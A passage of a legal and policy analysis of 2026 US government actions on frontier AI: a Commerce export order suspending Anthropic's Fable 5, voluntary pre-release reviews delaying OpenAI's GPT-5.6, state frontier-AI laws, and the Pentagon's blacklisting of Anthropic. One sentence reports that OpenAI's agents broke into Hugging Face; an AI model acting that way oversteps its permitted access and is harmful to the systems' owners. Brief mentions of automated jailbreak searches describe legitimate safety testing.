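This theory could justify a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he restricted named models rather than particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers would help to make. An answer about planning a wedding, for example, has nothing to do with export control. To ban all use because some answers might be dangerous, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers. Joe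 Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, raise the more basic objection that Congress and BIS designed these controls for known parties exchanging fixed information, while a model produces new answers for anyone who asks.

### Access over the internet

The June order went furthest in treating use of the model as an export. BIS had considered similar services three times before. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power through the cloud is not exporting anything if it sends the customer no controlled software or technology. The company that requested the advice also asked whether it had to check its users' nationality, which Anthropic could not do quickly in June. In 2011 BIS issued another opinion, on deemed exports in cloud computing. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) complained that this opinion still had not clearly settled the question.

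The third opinion, from 2014, is closest to the Anthropic case. A company asked about an online store where customers run a program on the provider's servers without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who reviewed the three opinions, concluded that a company could offer such a service abroad without an export licence. Fable 5 works in much the same way because the model stays on the server.

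BIS can change its interpretation, and it wrote these opinions before anyone sold access to a model that could find software flaws by itself. But companies had relied on the opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. BIS's 2016 rules also weaken his position. According to Harvard Law Review, the agency explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology to anyone. A Fable 5 user learns almost nothing about how the model works internally.

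The rules on ordinary software support the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A company makes a deemed export if it gives controlled source code to a foreign engineer in California, but not if it gives her only the object code. A person using Fable 5 gets less than object code, because the model never reaches her computer. This exclusion doesn't cover customers abroad, since sending object code out of the country is still an export. For them, Anthropic would have to rely on the fact that it sends only answers.

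The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. With enough access, the rival can gain much of the model's ability without copying the weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this, so the company could not easily dismiss the risk.

Harvard Law Review answers that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, and the rules still exclude object code. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because distillation may be a faster and cheaper way to acquire a valuable ability than taking apart a compiled program, and the object-code exclusion was not written with distillation in mind. A better answer is that distillation takes a very large number of requests. The risk of distillation could justify limits on bulk use, or a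 ban on customers linked to rival developers, but it does not explain why a Canadian who asks for help with one program has received an export of the model.

Anthropic might also have used the exception for published software. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible because so many people could use Fable 5. The defence seems weaker than the argument about access and is difficult to combine with it. If customers never received the software, it is hard to argue that Anthropic published it to them.

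The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by letting BIS control foreigners' remote use of technology that already falls under the export rules. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as evidence that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable, though Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Together with the three opinions, the bill makes the government's position on remote access look weak.

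### Sanctions and the exemption for information

The Treasury's sanctions powers may suit an online service better than export controls do, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block many kinds of dealings with foreigners, not only exports. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

But Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from these powers in the Berman Amendment. A model's answers might qualify, although the Treasury applies the exemption to material that already exists, and a model writes its answers on request. Other problems, according to Harvard Law Review, are that the existing emergency order on information technology deals mainly with imports and foreign adversaries, and that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

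The Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from the sanctions law, also limits the first of Lutnick's two powers behind the June order. The statute on emerging technology forbids Commerce to use that power against anything the sanctions law exempts. If a court decided that a model's answers were informational materials, that power could not cover them. Harvard Law Review treats the amendment as a limit that export controls lack, which is not quite right for the June order.

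### Free speech and the courts

In two cases that began in the 1990s, American courts considered whether software is speech and whether export controls can restrict it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on his website. The government required each of them to get a licence first.

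Two federal appeals courts heard First Amendment challenges to the export licensing rules, but neither case produced a final ruling on them. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the other court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid.

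The reasoning in *Junger* would help Anthropic more with answers than with weights. People can read source code, but they can't learn much by reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. The answers are mostly ordinary text, and American users lost them too. The government could say that it objected to what the code in some answers does, not to any idea it expresses. *Junger* allows for this distinction, but the government would still have to show that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it. That would be difficult because other models can produce the same proof of concept.

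A challenger would still face a hard case. Cremean argues that courts usually uphold the government's export decisions. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution. Despite the exemption, Commerce must hold a public comment period for emerging technology, because the export statute itself requires one.

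Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over its supply-chain-risk designation suggests that judges can differ about how far to defer to the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security concerns, while the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's evidence "slim". Judges would probably defer most on how dangerous Fable 5 was, and they have less reason to defer on what the word "export" means.

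### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the June order on June 23. Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Some of Legion's programmers work in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion called the harm "existential" because it could not regain the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension.

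Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on it. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Business Standard that the government could do the same to OpenAI (*AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

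*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended about two weeks later, when the company dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced the same threat (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

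If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. It made that argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (US District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a case about export rules for 3-D-printed gun files, after it stopped regulating the files under those rules. Courts sometimes hear a case anyway if the dispute is likely to recur and always ends too quickly for a ruling. Even so, a short order is hard to test in court, because Commerce can impose it in a day and withdraw it before a judge decides, and the company with the most at stake may prefer to negotiate.

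### What Congress asked

Four members of the House, two from each party, questioned the order's legal basis while the models were still offline. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter dated June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process for identifying an emerging technology, and what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested them by the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. They requested answers by June 26, and Lutnick partly lifted the order that day.

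Kessler answered some of these points at the July hearing. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When she asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. His statement that the letter needed no review by other agencies may be correct for the military-intelligence rule, but it does not answer the House members' question about emerging technology, because the statute requires several departments to take part in identifying such technology.

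Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review of its models. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. The threat is credible even though the legal case for the June order is weak. A developer that ignored such an order would risk criminal penalties, and one that obeyed and sued could lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled.

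## Release delayed by request: voluntary review before launch in the United States

The June export order applied to models that were already on sale. Officials have less leverage before a launch. No federal AI statute lets them delay a release while they test the model, so they have to ask the developer. Some developers have had testing agreements with the government since 2024, and in June 2026 the White House went further and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6.

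### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration turned into CAISI the following year. The agreements let government staff test new models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give similar early access in May 2026. The testers got no say over release dates. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of who may halt a machine or an AI system, concludes that the GPT-5.6 delay rested on these voluntary agreements.

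Meta was the last major US developer without a voluntary review agreement. The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* relays a New York Times report of June 23 that officials were pressing the company by email. Meta replied that it hoped to sign soon, and it is unclear whether it did. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a different document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. According to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, that accord commits companies to internal controls, a team that checks them, outside assessments and a board committee to review the results. The four measures do not include government testing, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding".

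The White House had meanwhile been working on a more formal review. Trump was due to sign an order in May but postponed the signing a few hours beforehand, saying he disliked parts of the order and worried about competition with China. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that the draft would have given the government 90 days with each new model. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days.

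Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials.

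The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not at public launch as press accounts often suggest, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts. Under the order, a developer could hand over a model on March 1, let a bank and a power company start using it on March 31, and open it to the public in June.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause covers only that section, so it doesn't prove, as administration officials have claimed, that companies remain free to release what they like. Section 5 preserves every authority that agencies already have by law, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

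The order also shifted influence from CAISI, a civilian body, to the security agencies. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times, reports that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. They also had it take down its May announcement about Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued testing without publishing the results.

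### A framework without a public text

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Semafor that they met the deadline, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. On August 4 more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent people to the White House to review what Forlini (2026), in Fortune, calls the current draft. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the participants were still discussing whether to meet again about the details. The text may therefore have been less final than the official suggested.

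The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and only companies that may take part learn the details. Reporters have established fairly little. Participation is voluntary, the government can have a model for up to 30 days, and the programme covers only closed models. The threshold for a covered model is classified. Officials have not said publicly what test result would lead them to request a delay, or what happens if the developer disagrees.

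The programme's exemption for open-weight models is odd on safety grounds. Review before release is most valuable for these models because nobody can recall their weights once they are published. The exemption is easier to understand politically. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned against early limits on open models, and a voluntary American programme could not have reached the Chinese developers who publish many of the strongest ones.

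Responsibility for the programme is also unclear. In early August the White House had not put any one official in charge, and Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick were leading the work jointly. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on August 27 that the agency wanted "access to all the models", as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* reports. He did not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Kosiba was talking partly about acquiring AI for the NSA's own use, which gives the agency a reason to want early access that is unrelated to whether a model should be released to the public.

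### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before launch, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect to start with only about 20 customers or to need government approval for each one.

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman also spoke on June 24 to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of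 the government had tested and approved the model.

The limited release began on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman's memo to staff, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, says officials were approving access customer by customer. Requiring approval for each customer, rather than just being told who they were, would amount to licensing in practice, though not in law. The memo is probably closer to what happened, since OpenAI had reasons to sound relaxed in public, although blaming the government for a delay may also have suited Altman when he wrote to his own staff.

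In the same post, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It had accepted the arrangement for the time being because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who disputed the phrase "green light": "No such permission is required or granted." Both accounts can be true, because no law required OpenAI to have permission, but it still waited until officials were satisfied.

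It is difficult to judge what the 13 days achieved. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, but Fortune (2026) notes that he did not describe them, and CAISI was under instructions not to publish. OpenAI had already tested the model extensively itself, using more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. It had also tested the model on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, where the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. The government's testers may have found something that this work had missed, but the public has no way to know.

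OpenAI would probably have phased the release to some extent without the government's request, because it cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for doing so. The government made the first group very small and had a say in who was in it.

The request had a similar outcome to the order against Anthropic, in that approved institutions got access before the public. The request delayed OpenAI's general release by 13 days, while the order kept Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The request did much less damage because no hospital or software company had yet built anything on GPT-5.6.

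### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In August, OpenAI delayed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking abilities. No one has reported that the government requested the delay, and a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the plan (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, a level at which the company's rules require stronger safeguards during development and before release.

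Altman confirmed in early September that the government had reviewed Astra too. He said the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). OpenAI again released the model in stages, first to some cybersecurity customers and then to other paying customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

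Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, because the model failed the company's own safety requirements. No government request is publicly known to have led to an outcome this strict.

### The report of rejected models

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published by Axios on December 6, VandeHei (2026) claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and adds that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

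VandeHei names no official, model or date for this claim, and does not say how many he means by "several". The article's report that the government asked developers to pause work related to breaking encryption has much better support, because OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed in a joint statement that they found weaknesses in some encryption. That shows he had good access to people who knew about one secret matter, but it does not confirm what he says about models.

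The claim about closer scrutiny is believable, since Executive Order 14409 has the NSA director decide which models qualify for review. The sentence about rejected models is harder to assess. If "pulled back" refers to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, it adds little. The claim that models were "rejected" would be new, and it contradicts the White House's July statement that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Until someone names a model, that claim should count as an unconfirmed report from a well-connected journalist.

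If this is true, it matters because a model that officials reject before it is announced has no customers to complain, sue or write to Congress. The Fable 5 order became public within hours because customers lost a service.

### Why companies agree

The obvious explanation for why companies agree to voluntary review is that they fear a government order. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) observes that after what happened to Fable 5, AI companies need to keep the government happy. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly concludes that participation may be close to mandatory in practice.

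Fear of government action can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because the company had been sharing models for testing since 2024 and began previewing GPT-5.6 before Commerce acted against Anthropic. Fear better explains why OpenAI accepted terms it openly disliked. When the request to limit GPT-5.6 became public on June 25, Fable 5 had been offline for almost two weeks, and Altman could see what might happen if OpenAI refused.

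Developers also have financial reasons to agree to a review. Large developers sell to the government, and Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that they were pitching safety ideas in August partly to keep their federal contracts. OpenAI was also considering when to go public, which gave it a strong interest in avoiding a sudden shutdown. Skipping the review could also hurt a developer's reputation, since the decision would be very hard to explain after a serious incident.

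The developers also worry about their own models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the company voluntarily gave up sales through its decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has gone further and argued for mandatory testing, with a government power to block dangerous models. A company that is unsure what its model can do has good reason to want testers who know how foreign intelligence services attack computers.

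My best reading of the record would be that these motives produce different kinds of delay.

 Concern about safety accounts for the delays that OpenAI chose itself, and fear of an order for the customer limits that it objected to.

### Speed and secrecy, without rules or appeal

The best argument for voluntary review is that it already exists, while Congress still has not set the basic rules Altman expected after he testified there in 2023. A request can take effect the same day, and officials can tailor it to one model and drop it when testing ends.

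Secrecy also has a sound purpose. A published report on how a model breaks into a browser would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them. The government can also contribute more than it used to. A former federal official told CyberScoop that in earlier testing, agencies relied heavily on the companies to explain what they expected their models to do, but agencies now feel ready to examine a model themselves.

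Secrecy is much easier to justify for the tests than for the rules. The White House could publish who makes the decision, how long a review may last and what a developer can do if it disagrees, without revealing any software flaws. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards for evaluating models, and complained of ad hoc instructions that kept changing. Companies that were not at the meeting may have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms they haven't seen.

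A developer that thinks officials are wrong has nowhere to appeal. The executive order creates no rights enforceable in court, and a judge would struggle to find a decision to review, because the White House says it neither grants nor refuses permission. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech could sue over the export order, but a company that loses early access to a model after a private conversation between OpenAI and the White House has much less to show a court.

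The choice of early users also creates a risk of favouritism. A bank that gets a powerful model first can repair its systems before its competitors, and a software company gets several weeks with a better programming tool. CNBC has reported that the new process could give the White House a decisive role in choosing these companies, including those in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak (Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases.

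There is no public evidence that officials picked the GPT-5.6 partners for political reasons, but the risk is real. In April the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only days in the job, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Published criteria would make it easier to tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

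A voluntary system is also least effective with the developers that most need checking. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing without being pressed. A company that cared less about safety, or had no federal contracts to lose, could refuse. Officials would then have to choose between allowing the release and issuing an export order of doubtful legality.

### What state law compels

Some American developers do have binding duties, which come from state law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the three main laws.

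| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states; annual independent audits from 2028 |

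None of these duties requires a developer to wait for an official's approval. Perez finds that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no power to interrupt a system. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and auditors can criticise a developer's safeguards but cannot stop a launch.

The penalties are modest too. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expected to earn far more from launching on time might pay the fine.

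California can make a developer publish its safety rules but can't hold back a model. The White House can get a developer to hold back a model, as it did with GPT-5.6, but the developer has no legal duty to agree and the public sees very little of the process. State laws could still affect releases indirectly, because a developer that has published a promise to withhold dangerous models will be pressed to explain itself if it releases one.

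### The fight over pre-emption

Federal pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, could remove even these duties. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome, and raised the possibility of using federal grants to press states to drop them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so full pre-emption would need Congress.

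OpenAI wants one national standard in place of the state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has proposed getting California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws first, which Congress could then adopt nationwide. Anthropic opposes overriding the state laws unless Congress replaces them with something at least as strong. Both positions would leave developers with a single set of rules, but the companies disagree over what happens if Congress passes a weak law.

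The companies have spent money promoting these views. Anthropic lobbied against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that wants stricter oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. By late 2025 it was spending $1.1 million a month on lobbying. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterms and those favouring safety rules did well. In its assessment, this makes strong federal legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

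## Government contracts, blacklisting and the leverage of public money

A government that pays for a developer's work can influence the developer without any rule about AI, by attaching conditions to the money or by stopping payment. Its leverage depends on how much income the developer would lose and how easily the developer could replace it.

### A funding pause in virology

In October 2014 the White House announced that the US government would not fund new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread through the air among mammals. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities. A laboratory might pass bird flu from ferret to ferret until it spreads between them through the air, to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. Critics feared that an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic.

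*US government lifts ban on risky pathogen research* (Reardon, Nature, 2017) reports that the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, stopped funding 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue. The agency lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review procedure for grants for such research.

The government was able to maintain the pause for 38 months without passing a law because university virologists depend on grants, have no product to sell, and would struggle to find another funder for a high-security laboratory. But the pause applied only to work the government paid for, so officials could only ask laboratories with other funding to stop voluntarily.

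### How small the Pentagon's contract was

Frontier developers are in a very different position from virologists. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the August 2026 ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Spread evenly, that is at most $25 million a quarter. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion.

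$25 million ÷ $17,000 million ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.15%

At that rate Anthropic earns the full $200 million in about 26 hours. The share was larger when the two sides signed. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and $25 million would have been about 1.8% of it. As Anthropic grew, the contract's share of revenue fell by a factor of about 12 in a year. For comparison, the US government supplied 73% of Lockheed Martin's sales, according to the arms maker's annual report for 2024.

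The ceiling is an imperfect measure because the Pentagon might never have spent the full amount, and because the military also used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through contractors whose payments to Anthropic fell outside this agreement. But even if all defence-related income were ten times the ceiling, it would be about 1.5% of revenue.

Private money for infrastructure is larger still. Anthropic's securities filing lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, took in about $108 billion from data centres in one quarter, based on figures in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is about 400 times the most the Pentagon had agreed to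 pay.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later built versions for them called Claude Gov. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without human control.

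In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei explained his position in emails that later became court evidence. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not foresee what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records about millions of people, for instance, and a model could assemble them into a profile of each person.

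Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have barely restricted it in practice. The argument was mainly about who decides what a model may do when the law is unclear or changes.

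Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. His practical objection deserves weight, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more broadly that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

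These are good reasons to buy from someone else, which Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon do, but weaker reasons to call the company a threat to national security. Michael has since described the limits more broadly, saying in a CNBC interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The court papers show only the two narrower limits still in dispute when the talks failed.

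### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since a company considered a danger to the supply chain would not normally be considered essential to it.

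Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

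Civilian agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, withdrew Anthropic's models from its AI service. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency told its teams to pause work that used the models.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the notice the next day. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract, saying they were "very close here". Within days the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and it cancelled the $200 million agreement.

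Hegseth used two laws that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) notes that lawmakers wrote the newer law, from 2018, with Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic knew of no earlier designation under the section Hegseth used. The 2018 law normally gives a supplier 30 days to answer the evidence before a decision. Hegseth skipped that step by declaring an urgent national security need, even though he was letting the military keep using Claude for up to six months.

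### Two lawsuits, two results

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, and it filed both cases on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation made under the older law, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's boycott. The government then removed that designation and took steps to let its employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

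The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's supply chain risk designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in early June.

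In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and the government largely abandoned that claim, arguing instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin also held that Hegseth had no power to order the boycott, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

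On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the law turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk.

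The rulings can stand together because the laws differ, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

| | Older law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
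| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |
| Position in early December 2026 | Not in force | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Washington majority reads "manipulate" so broadly that every major developer could meet this part of the definition, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon must still find that a ban is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority was willing to defer to it on both points. The fear of a tampered update also applies to any supplier. In San Francisco the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The Pentagon and its cloud providers reduce the risk by testing each version before approving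 it, though no test can cover every situation a model will encounter in war.

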